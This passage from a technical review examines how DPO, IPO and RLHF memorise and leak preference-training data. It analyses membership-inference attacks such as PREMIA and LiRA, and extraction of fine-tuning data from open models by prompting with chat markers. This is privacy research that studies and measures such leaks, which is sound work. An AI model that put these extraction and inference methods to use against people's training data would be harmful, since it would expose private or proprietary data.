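IPO memorised about 20 times as much of SD.Base as RLHF did. But the two runs differed in several other ways, some of which could have widened the gap.

The base models differed. The RLHF policy had trained on billions of tokens of code in the test's format, which puts the code that follows a gap before the code that fills it, and had then been fine-tuned on 100,000 public Python examples. Pappu and colleagues describe no such preparation for Gemma.

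This matters because the starting models were also the controls. A control that is good at the task will produce many targets without the training under study, and those examples are excluded from the count. In one of the tests by Meeus and colleagues, a trained model produced near-copies of 1.6% of functions and the control produced near-copies of 1.2%, so most of the matches were not evidence of memorisation from that training. If Gemma was a weaker control than the fine-tuned Gemini Nano-1, some of the lines counted as memorised after IPO would not have counted in the RLHF test.

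All the programs also use the same imaginary library. A model that trains on thousands of them will learn the library's conventions and may then complete an unseen program correctly, an advantage no control had. Direct fine-tuning and IPO could both gain matches this way because they expose the model to the targets, while the RLHF policy was given only the code around them. Testing the trained models on synthetic programs held out of training would show how large the effect is.

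The labels also differ from those in most preference tuning, because neither method used human comparisons of two answers. The reward model learned from each labelled example separately, so it did not need pairs. IPO needs two responses to each prompt, but every example in SD.Base has a single response with a positive label. Pappu and colleagues do not explain how they found the rejected responses. They may have taken a segment from an unrelated program, as they did to make negative examples for the public code, or used a different line from the same program or a model's output.

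The choice of rejected response could greatly affect the result, because the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found is most likely when the chosen and rejected responses are similar. In SD.Links, the obvious rejected response is the same line with its original file path. If IPO trained on that pair, the similarity of the two lines may help explain why it reproduced so few of the paths. If the responses in SD.Base were clearly different, IPO could have raised the probability of the chosen line instead. This is speculation, but it shows why the reproduction rate on one subset can't be generalised to IPO as a whole.

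The low rate on SD.Links also has a simpler explanation. The researchers assigned the 100 paths to programs at random, so nothing in a prompt indicates which path belongs there. A model that had learned the list of paths but not the assignment would still pick the right one about 1% of the time. IPO's 0.6% could therefore come from a model that almost never writes the invented paths or from one that often writes them in the wrong places. The second would be a serious leak if the paths were real. Pappu and colleagues do not report how often the IPO models wrote any of the 100 paths.

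The paper does not report τ, the learning rate or the number of epochs for IPO, although it lists the last two for its other runs. The number of epochs matters because repetition is one of the main causes of memorisation.

Their own results suggest how much such details can change the rates. Two models were fine-tuned for 18 epochs on the same synthetic programs at the same learning rates, and apparently differed only in the public code used alongside those programs. One memorised 9% of SD.Base and the other 17.6%. Both runs used learning rates at least 50 times those of the control, and both models had much lower completion scores (about 0.51 against 0.71). The 17.6% therefore came from unusually aggressive fine-tuning, and its closeness to IPO's 18.2% may be a coincidence.

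Even so, the gap between IPO and RLHF on SD.Base is unlikely to be entirely an artefact. The twentyfold difference is much larger than the twofold variation between the fine-tuning runs, and it is consistent with how the methods work, since IPO computes its loss on the recorded text and the RLHF policy never receives that text. The experiment is good evidence that IPO can reproduce preference data at rates similar to fine-tuning and that RLHF, in these settings, hardly does so, but the size of the difference is much less certain.

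It is unclear how much of this applies to DPO. Pappu and colleagues chose IPO because it had "demonstrated superior performance over DPO in the literature", citing Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who had tested the two only on bandit problems. DPO trains on the same text as IPO, so it should be able to memorise it too. But its gradient weakens at different margins, and it may raise the probability of the chosen response more or less than IPO does. A direct test would train DPO, IPO and RLHF from the same starting model on the same pairs, and use that starting model as the control.

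*Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) uses DPO with the same loss throughout and examines whether adding preference pairs that favour privacy changes signs of memorisation. It compares different training data under one method, so it does not settle whether DPO memorises more than RLHF.

### Chosen responses that enter before preference training

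Developers often fine-tune on the chosen responses first, as Rafailov and colleagues did, so the model can memorise that text before preference training begins. The privacy implications depend on who wrote the responses.

In *From SFT to RL* (2026), the fine-tuned model generates eight answers to each question and a judging procedure sorts them into preferred and rejected, so the chosen text is something the model could already produce. In the text-generation task of *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), the chosen response is a reference text from the dataset and the rejected one comes from a model. A developer who fine-tunes on those reference texts and then runs DPO trains the policy on them twice, with a different loss each time.

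Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce text more directly than DPO does, because the DPO loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives an idealised example with three possible responses. The DPO loss is zero even though the chosen response has a probability of only 20%, the rejected response has a probability of 0%, and a response that isn't in the data has a probability of 80%. A test that uses greedy decoding would miss the training text in this model but recover it from a fully fine-tuned one.

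If a model recites a chosen response after fine-tuning and preference training, a tester needs the fine-tuned model as a control to tell which stage was responsible. Pappu and colleagues used this control in their RLHF test, comparing the policy with the model its training started from.

Text from fine-tuning may also persist to different degrees under the two methods. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that models tend to forget examples from early in training unless those examples are repeated. DPO on the same chosen responses would repeat that text, whereas reinforcement learning presents only the prompts. But DPO can also make a chosen response less likely and so help to erase it. Pappu and colleagues measured persistence only through reinforcement learning.

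### Extracting post-training data from open models

Some developers release both a model and its training data, which gives researchers another way to study memorisation. Chat models learn a format during post-training in which markers separate the user's messages from the model's. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave a model only the markers that open a conversation and a user's turn, so they needed no knowledge of any training example. The model then generated a user's question and an answer to it, and the researchers searched the published data for the closest match.

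The first test used OLMo 2, an open model with 939,000 examples of supervised fine-tuning data. Almost none of 100,000 outputs counted as memorised when compared with this data by edit distance, using a similarity threshold of 0.9. Comparing a million newly generated outputs by embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning, gave a much higher rate. The researchers estimate that string matching undercounts memorisation by at least a factor of ten.

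In one example, the model produced a multiple-choice arithmetic question that was also in the training data, with the same correct answer and nearly the same worked solution but different wrong options. The embedding similarity was 0.986, but the string similarity was 0.699. The edit-distance threshold in the code study would also have rejected such a match.

Barbero and colleagues use a broader notion of memorisation, and their check is weaker because they had no control model trained on everything except the fine-tuning data. A model that has learned the general form of the fine-tuning questions could write a close variant of one without having stored any particular question. They also found that examples were more likely to be memorised if similar text appeared in earlier stages of training, so some of the text they extracted may not come from fine-tuning.

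Their method shows that commercial value can leak without exact copying. They filtered the outputs to get about 930,000 synthetic examples and fine-tuned a smaller OLMo 2 base model on them. On most benchmarks, this model performed about as well as one trained on the original data, but it scored about 50% on a test of following instructions, compared with about 66% for the model trained on the original data.

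They also extracted questions from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with PPO on questions with known answers. Among 100,000 outputs, they found some training questions word for word. Many training questions had become more likely than under the base model, in some cases rising in probability from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. The researchers found this surprising because PPO is not designed to make its prompts more likely, and they left the cause to future work.

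This result can be compatible with the code study's finding that under 0.5% of reinforcement learning prompts were memorised, because the two tests measure different things. Pappu and colleagues gave the model half of a prompt and required it to produce the rest as its most likely continuation. Barbero and colleagues searched a very large sample of outputs for any training question. A question with a probability of 10⁻⁵ turns up about once in 100,000 outputs, so their search can find it even though the model would hardly ever produce it in normal use.

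Neither of their experiments tests preference pairs. The Open-Reasoner-Zero data consists of questions and answers, with no chosen and rejected responses. OLMo 2 was trained with DPO on 378,000 examples, but they searched only its supervised fine-tuning data. The same search could cover the DPO data. To attribute a match to DPO, researchers would also need to run the search on the model from just before the DPO stage and compare how often the chosen and rejected responses appear in each model's output.

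## Tests of whether an outsider can tell which pairs were used

An attacker can sometimes tell which pairs a policy was trained on even if the policy never reproduces them. In *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compared DPO and PPO directly on this kind of leak. They trained language models with each method on the same preference data, then measured how well an attacker could distinguish training pairs from unseen ones. (This is not the Feng group that analysed DPO's gradient in 2024.) On one dataset, DPO models were far easier to attack than PPO models. On the other, the gap was small for the larger models, and in two cases PPO models were slightly easier to attack.

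### Scoring a response and scoring a pair

The attacker needs the text in question and access to two models, the policy and a reference model. PREMIA, the attack that Feng and colleagues designed for preference data, scores a single response by a ratio of probabilities:

$$\rho(y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Without the division, the attack would mostly pick out text that any model finds likely. A high ratio is evidence of training if the response was the chosen one, and a low ratio if it was the rejected one, so the attacker must already know the label. For a whole pair, the score is the difference between the two ratios:

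$$\Delta\rho=\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)$$

In the earlier landlord example, training raised the chosen answer's log-probability by 4 and lowered the rejected answer's by 56. The chosen answer's probability ratio is e⁴, or about 55, and the rejected answer's is practically zero, so the pair scores about 55. A pair whose probabilities have not changed scores 0. If the chosen answer's log-probability had instead fallen by 20 and the rejected answer's by 80, the margin would still be 60, but the score would be about 2 billionths, and the attack would miss the pair even though training had affected it just as strongly.

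Taking logarithms of the ratios avoids this, because the difference between the logarithms is h. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* adapts PREMIA in this way, using the average log-probability per token.

### How to read an AUC

Feng and colleagues report each attack's success as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly picked training example scores higher than a randomly picked unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three training pairs score 55, 8 and 0.5, and three unseen pairs score 10, 1 and 0.2. The score of 55 is higher than all three unseen scores, 8 is higher than two and 0.5 is higher than one. The training pair therefore scores higher in six of the nine possible comparisons, so the AUC is 6/9, or 0.67.

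Even an attack with a high AUC can be wrong about most of the pairs it flags if few of the candidates were in the training data. Suppose an attack flags 60% of training pairs and 5% of unseen ones. If half of the candidates were in the training data, 92% of its flags are correct. If only 1% of them were, 11% of its flags are correct. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found a drop of this kind outside preference tuning. It tested LiRA, a strong attack that compares models trained with an example to models trained without it. With realistic proportions of training examples, LiRA's precision on models that generalised well fell from near-perfect to much lower levels.

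### What the comparison found

One of the two datasets comes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and the chosen answer is the one with more votes. The other is based on IMDB film reviews, and the chosen response is the one with positive sentiment. Feng and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on the chosen responses, then trained it further with PPO or DPO. They used 80,000 Stack Exchange examples and 20,000 from IMDB, and took unseen examples from separate evaluation data. The table gives the AUC for whole pairs, with the fine-tuned model as the reference.

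| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | IMDB, DPO | IMDB, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.899 | 0.515 | 0.771 | 0.549 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.910 | 0.536 | 0.762 | 0.528 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.916 | 0.517 | 0.704 | 0.520 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.928 | 0.519 | 0.692 | 0.519 |
| Open-llama 3B | 0.934 | 0.516 | 0.509 | 0.517 |
| Open-llama 7B | 0.907 | 0.526 | 0.500 | 0.512 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.932 | 0.522 | 0.556 | 0.513 |

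The same attack on single Stack Exchange responses gave AUCs of 0.73 to 0.86 for these DPO models and 0.51 to 0.53 for the PPO models. Whole pairs were easier to identify because the attack could use the changes in both responses' probabilities.

The large gap depends on having a suitable reference model. The researchers also tried older attacks, such as one that measures the probability the policy assigns to the text. Against DPO models, these attacks never exceeded an AUC of about 0.63. For the four GPT-2 models on Stack Exchange, the older attacks had a higher AUC against PPO than against DPO in 11 of 40 comparisons, though never by more than 0.012.

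PPO's figures may overstate its leakage. An attack with no signal should have an AUC below 0.5 about half the time, but none of the several hundred AUCs in the paper is below 0.5. PPO models may leak slightly, or the researchers may have reported each attack in whichever direction gave the higher AUC. In the second case, values around 0.52 are compatible with no leakage.

### Model size and the difficulty of the task

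Among the GPT-2 models, the larger ones were slightly easier to attack on Stack Exchange and harder to attack on IMDB. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to task difficulty. When they trained Mistral 7B with DPO on IMDB, it ranked over 90% of pairs correctly within the first fifth of an epoch. This fits the DPO loss, whose gradient on most pairs shrinks once the policy has learned the simple rule of preferring positive text. No such rule identifies the better of two technical answers on Stack Exchange. But the datasets also differ in size and text source, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

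The two reversals on IMDB do not show that PPO leaks more. For Open-llama 7B, the AUC after DPO was 0.594 for chosen responses and 0.611 for rejected ones, compared with 0.510 and 0.526 after PPO. A good attack on the whole pair should do at least as well as an attack on either response alone, yet PREMIA's score for the pair was exactly at chance. DPO had left a weak signal of which responses were used, and subtracting one response's ratio from the other's apparently removed it.

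Length also affected detection in the GPT-2 models trained on IMDB, where longer chosen responses were easier to detect and longer rejected ones were harder. The researchers point out that fine-tuning had already made the chosen responses more likely, so dividing by the fine-tuned model's probability should cancel part of the signal. But that would make long chosen responses harder to detect, not easier.

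### The theoretical argument

Feng and colleagues also argue from theory that DPO must leak more than PPO because it overfits more and overfitting makes membership easier to infer.

The claim about overfitting rests on three errors. The reward error ε_r is the largest gap between the estimated reward and the true one. The prompt error ε_x comes from having a limited sample of prompts, and the response error ε_y from having only a few recorded responses to each. PPO can generate new responses to a prompt, while DPO has only the recorded ones. The paper bounds how far each policy's average true reward falls short of the best possible:

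| Where the reward is measured | Bound for PPO | Bound for DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 2ε_r + 2ε_x | 2ε_r |
| Whole population | 2ε_r + 2ε_x | 2ε_r + 2ε_x + 2ε_y |

DPO has the smaller bound on the training data and the larger one on the population, which the researchers interpret as overfitting. (Their proof for PPO on the training data actually ends with 2ε_y in place of 2ε_x. That makes more sense, since both methods train on the same prompts, and it leaves the comparison unchanged.)

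To get from overfitting to membership, they use a result on the best possible attack. An attacker who starts from even odds should believe that example z was in the training data with probability

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\left(\frac{\tau_z-\ell(z)}{T}\right)\right]$$

where ℓ(z) is the model's loss on the example, T measures the randomness of training, and the average is over the rest of the training data. The threshold τ_z (unrelated to IPO's τ) depends on how well models typically do on z. If the threshold is the same for every example, a lower loss always means a higher probability of membership. The researchers then argue that DPO's optimum has a loss on each training pair at least as low as PPO's.

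The argument has serious gaps. It sets β to zero for simplicity, which removes the KL penalty. At β = 0, the DPO loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69, for every policy, so there is nothing to optimise. The analysis replaces this loss with an objective based on DPO's implicit reward, but that reward is β times a log-ratio, so it is also zero. The experiments, by contrast, used a β of 0.4 for DPO and a KL coefficient of 0.1 for PPO. Because the theory only covers unregularised training, it can't show how the strength of regularisation changes the leak.

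A larger upper bound does not imply a larger error. If all three errors are 0.1, the bounds on the population shortfall are 0.4 for PPO and 0.6 for DPO, but the actual shortfalls could still be 0.3 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO. The bounds also use the same ε_r for both methods, although a separate reward model and DPO's implicit reward can differ in accuracy.

The constant threshold ignores the problem that PREMIA was built to solve, which is that some answers are so conventional that any model gives them a low loss. PREMIA corrects for this by dividing by the reference model's probability. The proof also compares the loss under DPO's implicit reward with the loss under PPO's learned reward, but the two have no common scale. Even a lower DPO loss on every training pair would not help an attacker if the loss were equally low on unseen pairs.

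A second theorem drops the constant threshold and applies to any method that overfits. Its lower bound on the quantity inside σ is

$$\log\left(1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{n\alpha}\Big)^{n}\right)-\frac{\ell(z)}{T}$$

where n is the number of training examples and a smaller α means a lower training loss. The expression inside the logarithm is a probability and the loss is never negative, so the bound can't rise above zero. Since σ(0) is 50%, the theorem never guarantees the attacker more than the even odds assumed at the start. With 80,000 examples, α = 0.5 and zero loss on the example, it guarantees 46%. The researchers also conclude from it that smaller datasets carry a higher risk, but cutting the 80,000 examples to 100 changes that guarantee by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

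The experiments do not need this theory. PREMIA measures a close relative of h, which DPO widens directly and PPO does not.

### Other possible causes of the gap

DPO ran for three epochs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, and PPO for four at 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, about a ninth as high. DPO might have leaked less at a lower learning rate. But PPO still changed the policy considerably, so too little training alone doesn't explain its low AUC. For Mistral 7B on Stack Exchange, the average reward rose from −1.95 after fine-tuning to −0.77 after PPO, compared with −1.04 after DPO. These scores probably came from the reward model PPO was trained against, which would favour PPO in the comparison.

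An attack can also detect DPO training pairs after much lighter training. In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, the attack reached an average AUC of 0.804 over three runs on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained for 100 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Each attack set had only 83 to 100 training pairs, so the figure is imprecise. Since there were about as many training pairs as steps, most pairs had probably entered training only once.

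The Gemma experiment also avoids a problem with how Feng and colleagues chose their unseen examples. If the training and evaluation data differ in topic or date, an attack may detect that difference instead of membership. If the same question appears in both with different answers, the unseen pair will look partly familiar and the AUC will be too low. Feng and colleagues do not report checking for either. Their results call for caution because, after supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone, the attack reached 0.61 on the rejected answers, which the model had never trained on. Either training on other answers to the same questions or a difference between the two sets could explain this. The PPO model's 0.52 on the same answers suggests that any such difference is small. The Gemma experiment drew its training and unseen pairs at random from the same pool, so they should not differ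 systematically.

The mix of examples can also distort an AUC. When the same researchers added many synthetic pairs about privacy to the Gemma model's training data, the overall AUC was only 0.596, but it was 0.806 for helpfulness pairs, 0.813 for harmlessness pairs and 0.493 for the privacy pairs. Judging by the overall AUC, the people whose data was in the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs would have seemed safer than they were.

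Only someone with access to a reference model can carry out the attack. Developers often start from a public base model, which an attacker can use in place of the fine-tuned reference. With Mistral 7B, this substitution lowered the AUC for chosen Stack Exchange responses only from 0.803 to 0.771, while PPO stayed at about 0.52 with either reference. Using an Open-llama model of another size as the reference still gave AUCs of 0.86 to 0.88 for whole pairs. But the attacker also needs the policy's exact probabilities for a given text, which many commercial services do not provide. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that closed models need a different attack.

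### Whether later work confirms the ordering

Later studies support the finding that DPO leaks membership, but they provide less evidence on whether PPO leaks less. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) used Feng and colleagues' method to test DPO models on 1,000 training examples and 1,000 held-out ones. The attack still worked to some extent on models fine-tuned with a formal privacy method. Like the Gemma experiment, this test did not include PPO.

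*Auditing Preference-Based Post-Training of LLMs via Strong Membership Inference Attacks* compares several training methods using LiRA-J, a version of LiRA adapted to preference data. Its abstract reports differences in vulnerability and an analysis of regularisation, but does not rank the methods. *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* describes attacks as brittle when they avoid training extra reference models. PREMIA is an attack of that kind, so its failure against PPO is weak evidence that no attack would succeed.

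The best evidence about reinforcement learning comes from a use other than RLHF, in which a program checks the model's final answers to maths problems. *From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with supervised fine-tuning on 64 problems, with each problem used equally often in both. A loss-based attack had an AUC of 0.908 after two epochs of fine-tuning on the written solutions. After reinforcement learning, the AUC was 0.494, almost the same as for the untrained model.

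After reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy still differed between training and unseen problems. It rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the 64 training problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on 64 unseen ones. The final gap is only just distinguishable from chance, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 15.9 percentage points. Dai and colleagues conclude that attacks based on likelihood work best when training directly changes the likelihoods they measure. They also tested reinforcement learning with a reward for reconstructing the solution itself, and in that case the likelihoods did separate training examples from unseen ones. RLHF falls between these cases, because its reward comes from a model trained on the recorded responses. If that reward model had memorised the responses heavily, PPO might leak more about them than Feng and colleagues found.

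Attacks based on a model's behaviour do considerably better than attacks based on fixed text. In *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to detect which maths prompts a model had trained on. They sampled answers from the model before and after reinforcement learning and measured how much its success rate and its probabilities changed. This gave AUCs of 0.71 to 0.84, compared with 0.50 to 0.65 for attacks based on likelihood. At a threshold that wrongly flags one unseen prompt in a thousand, the attack caught 7% to 15% of the training prompts. Detection was close to guessing for problems the model could already solve, and easiest for those on which its success rate had changed. Standard regularisation during training offered limited protection.

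Liu and colleagues trained for up to 60 epochs and needed a program to check the answers, so they do not claim that their method extends directly to subjective preferences. Other work suggests that attackers need less than this. The method in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) needs only the model's outputs, because a model's reasoning becomes less varied on prompts it was trained on. *Leaky Students* (2026) studies models that learn from their own generated answers under the guidance of a teacher model. Newly generated answers revealed whether an example had been used in training, even though the student never received the reference answers as input during training.

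The advantage that Feng and colleagues found for PPO therefore applies to the recorded responses. They did not test whether an attacker could detect the prompts, which PPO does train on. A fairer comparison would train DPO and PPO policies from the same starting model to a similar reward, then attack both through their behaviour as well as their likelihoods.

Feng and colleagues did not attack a policy trained with IPO, whose finite target margin might not hide the training pairs. With τ = 0.1, an IPO policy that fits its data perfectly gives every training pair a margin of 5. If the margins of unseen pairs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, ranking pairs by margin gives an AUC of 0.5. But an attacker who ranks pairs by how close their margins are to 5 would separate the two groups almost perfectly.

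## Whether IPO overfits less than DPO in practice

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO only on bandit problems, with far more repetition than in normal preference tuning. Several groups have since trained language models with each loss on the same preference pairs, and their results conflict. IPO was steadier or did less damage in some experiments, made no clear difference in others, and seemed much worse in one.

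A strict test of overfitting would measure how much better a policy fits its training pairs than unseen ones, but five comparisons of DPO and IPO leave this gap out of their main results. They measure how often a judge prefers the policy's answers, how well it solves a task, how far it drifts from the reference model, or how much it loses abilities that the training pairs don't cover. A policy can get worse on all of these measures without fitting its training pairs any better than unseen ones.

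Even the strict test can mislead when it uses margins, because IPO's target limits how large the gap between training and unseen pairs can be. Suppose DPO produces an average margin of 60 on training pairs and 40 on unseen pairs, while IPO produces 5 and 2. The gap is 20 for DPO and only 3 for IPO, yet DPO's margin on unseen pairs is two-thirds of its training margin, while IPO's is only 40%. Ranking accuracy avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the size of the margins.

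### Overoptimisation within a single pass

In RLHF, overoptimisation means that the policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while the real quality of its answers stalls or falls. DPO and IPO have no separate reward model, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that policies trained with them deteriorate in much the same way. (Rafailov also led the original DPO paper.)

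They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. They then trained the models for one epoch on about 92,000 pairs with DPO, IPO or SLiC, which stops increasing a pair's margin once it reaches a threshold. They tried seven values of β for each loss. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

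With all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. A formula that earlier researchers had fitted to RLHF also described these curves well:

$$\text{win rate}\approx d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here a and b are fitted constants, and the win rate peaks where log d = a/b − 1. The exact shape is uncertain because a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

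Rafailov and colleagues report that IPO was less prone to overoptimisation than the other two losses and generally ended at a lower KL divergence for the same β. IPO caused little or no overoptimisation in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, but the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further and began to deteriorate almost immediately under every loss.

This deterioration cannot come from fitting the same pairs repeatedly, because it began before training had returned to any pair. In the weakly regularised runs, the win rate peaked after about a quarter of the epoch, or roughly 23,000 pairs. That is about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150.

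Rafailov and colleagues think the problem arises because these losses let probability move to responses outside the data. To test this, they trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree, first on three example paths and then on a single preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths outside the training data. The preferred path often lost probability as well, and repeated DPO runs with the same β gave noticeably different results. Even with only one pair to memorise, IPO's target did not keep the preferred path likely. Razin and colleagues found much the same with one-token answers.

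They also measured how accurately the policies ranked held-out pairs, which is half of the strict test. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no relationship to the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared within any one model size. A falling win rate is therefore poor evidence that a policy has become worse at ranking unseen pairs.

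Some of the deterioration may come from the policy learning rules that are too simple. Rafailov and colleagues found that a response's length predicted its implicit reward under DPO most strongly in the smallest model, and more strongly when they kept the policy closer to the reference model. More regularisation can thus make a policy more dependent on a crude feature such as length, even if it discourages the policy from memorising individual pairs.

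### Forgetting less and learning less

*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* uses "overfitting" in another sense, to mean the loss of abilities largely unrelated to the preference data. The experiment started with Mistral 7B models fine-tuned on either HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, or maths problems. Each model was then trained for one epoch on Anthropic's dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, measured what the preference data does teach. The table gives accuracy, with two figures for TruthfulQA because the paper scores it in two ways.

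| Test | Before preference training | After DPO | After IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84.1% | 80.1% | 81.7% |
| TruthfulQA, HellaSwag model | 28.0%, 43.5% | 35.3%, 49.8% | 31.3%, 45.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 64.8% | 58.9% | 58.5% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 17.0% | 12.9% | 12.2% |
| TruthfulQA, maths model | 31.2%, 45.2% | 35.1%, 49.1% | 32.7%, 46.2% |

IPO lost 2.4 percentage points on HellaSwag, against 4.0 for DPO. But the same IPO model gained less than half as much as DPO on TruthfulQA, so it may have forgotten less only because training changed it less. Among the maths models, IPO lost slightly more than DPO on both maths tests and still gained less on TruthfulQA. The differences on the maths tests, 0.4 and 0.7 points between single runs, are too small to rank the two methods.

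In a separate comparison in the same paper, across a wider range of benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 58.3% to 62.0% with DPO and to 59.1% with IPO. All the runs used the same learning rate and batch size and lasted one epoch, but the paper does not report β or τ. A fairer test of forgetting would use settings at which both methods gain equally from the preference data, then compare how much each forgets.

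### The same β regularises IPO more

Researchers often write β for the regularisation strength in both losses and try the same values for each. The same number holds IPO back more, as an approximation of the DPO loss shows. Near the start of training, when βh is small,

$$-\log\sigma(\beta h)\approx\frac{\beta^2}{8}\Big(h-\frac{2}{\beta}\Big)^2+\text{constant}$$

At the start of training, DPO's loss is approximately a squared loss with a target margin of 2/β, multiplied by β²/8. IPO's target margin is 1/(2τ), so DPO initially behaves like IPO with τ = β/4. If β and τ are both 0.1, DPO's initial target margin is effectively 20, while IPO's is 5. Optimisers such as Adam largely cancel the overall scale of a loss, so the factor of β²/8 has less effect than its size suggests.

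The two losses differ more as the margin grows. With τ = β/4, DPO's gradient halfway to the shared target is 54% of its initial size, and IPO's is 50%. At the target, DPO's gradient is still 24% of its initial size, while IPO's is zero. A comparison that sets β and τ to the same value mixes this difference in the shape of the losses with a fourfold difference in regularisation strength.

Rafailov and colleagues found lower KL divergences with IPO, which is partly what we would expect from this difference in scale. As printed, their IPO loss aims for a margin of 1/β, which is twice the usual target but half of DPO's initial 2/β. Their curves of win rate against KL divergence are a better test because they don't depend on how the regularisation strength is labelled. But if the IPO runs stopped at lower divergences, they would cover less of the range where performance declines.

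The most common result in IPO's favour is that it needs less tuning, and scale may explain this too. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *(N, K)-Puzzle*, trained a small GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) to combine N numbers arithmetically into a target K. (This is not the Zhang group that defined counterfactual memorisation.) Given 2, 3, 4 and 6, for example, the model can reach 24 with (4 + 6 − 2) × 3. A program can check every answer, so the results don't depend on a judge's taste.

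After supervised fine-tuning, the model solved 43.5% of new puzzles of familiar kinds and 8.8% of puzzles whose combination of N and K was new to it. Zhang and colleagues then built 86,000 preference pairs. The chosen responses were correct solutions from the fine-tuning data, and the rejected ones were the model's own mistakes. They trained for two epochs with each loss at several values of β. DPO needed a larger β to stay stable and avoid losing accuracy on familiar kinds of puzzle, while IPO's accuracy varied little with β.

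They attribute this to IPO's stronger built-in regularisation. That may be right, but IPO at a given value of β starts out like DPO at four times that value. If small values of β make DPO unstable, IPO would look steadier over the same range even if the shape of its loss made no difference. To separate the two explanations, they would have had to also test IPO at values of β down to a quarter of the lowest they used.

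The paper is also inconsistent about generalisation. Zhang and colleagues write in the text that IPO beat the fine-tuned model on both kinds of puzzle, but in the plot's caption that neither method improved generalisation. The main text has no table of the DPO and IPO results, and its only table of accuracies is for the reward model. IPO's gain on unfamiliar puzzles may have been real but too small for them to count as an improvement. They report the policies' accuracy on test puzzles but not on training puzzles, so DPO's decline at small β could be overfitting or the kind of deterioration that appeared within a single pass on TL;DR.

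Zhang and colleagues also used PPO to train a policy on the puzzles, with a learned reward model and no KL penalty. Its accuracy improved for about 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level.

### When researchers tune each loss separately

In more recent work, the difference between DPO and IPO looks small. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (published at ICML 2026), compared eight direct training methods, starting each from the same fine-tuned model. For every method they tried at least six regularisation strengths and, in most cases, several learning rates, then compared the best results after one epoch.

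On TL;DR, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had a win rate of 91.2% with DPO and 91.4% with IPO, up from 35.6% after fine-tuning alone. The DPO and IPO figures each have a standard error of about 1.3 points, based on 500 test posts. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback scored 19.0% with DPO and 19.1% with IPO on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, each with a margin of error of nearly two points. In a repeat of that experiment with Mistral 7B, IPO had the highest score of all eight methods on one benchmark.

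Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that many advantages claimed for one method over another disappear after proper tuning. Results depended more on whether a loss compares the two responses with each other, as DPO and IPO both do, or scores each separately. Even that difference was clear only on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

The last two columns show the target margins for the regularisation strengths that worked best, calculated as 2/β for DPO's initial target and 1/(2τ) for IPO's.

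| Model and data | Best β, DPO | Best τ, IPO | DPO's initial target | IPO's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, TL;DR | 0.05 | 0.005 | 40 | 100 |
| Llama 3B, UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 0.001 | 200 | 500 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 0.003 | 0.001 | 667 | 500 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.005 | 0.001 | 400 | 500 |

The best τ was 3 to 10 times smaller than the best β, a range that includes the factor of 4 from the approximation. In three of the four cases, IPO performed best with a looser target than DPO's.

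With the settings for the 8-billion-parameter model, the two losses are almost the same function over a wide range of margins. At a margin of 100, the gradient with respect to the margin is still 85% of its initial size for DPO and 80% for IPO. If most pairs ended the epoch below that margin, we would expect similar scores, and the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when IPO's limit takes effect.

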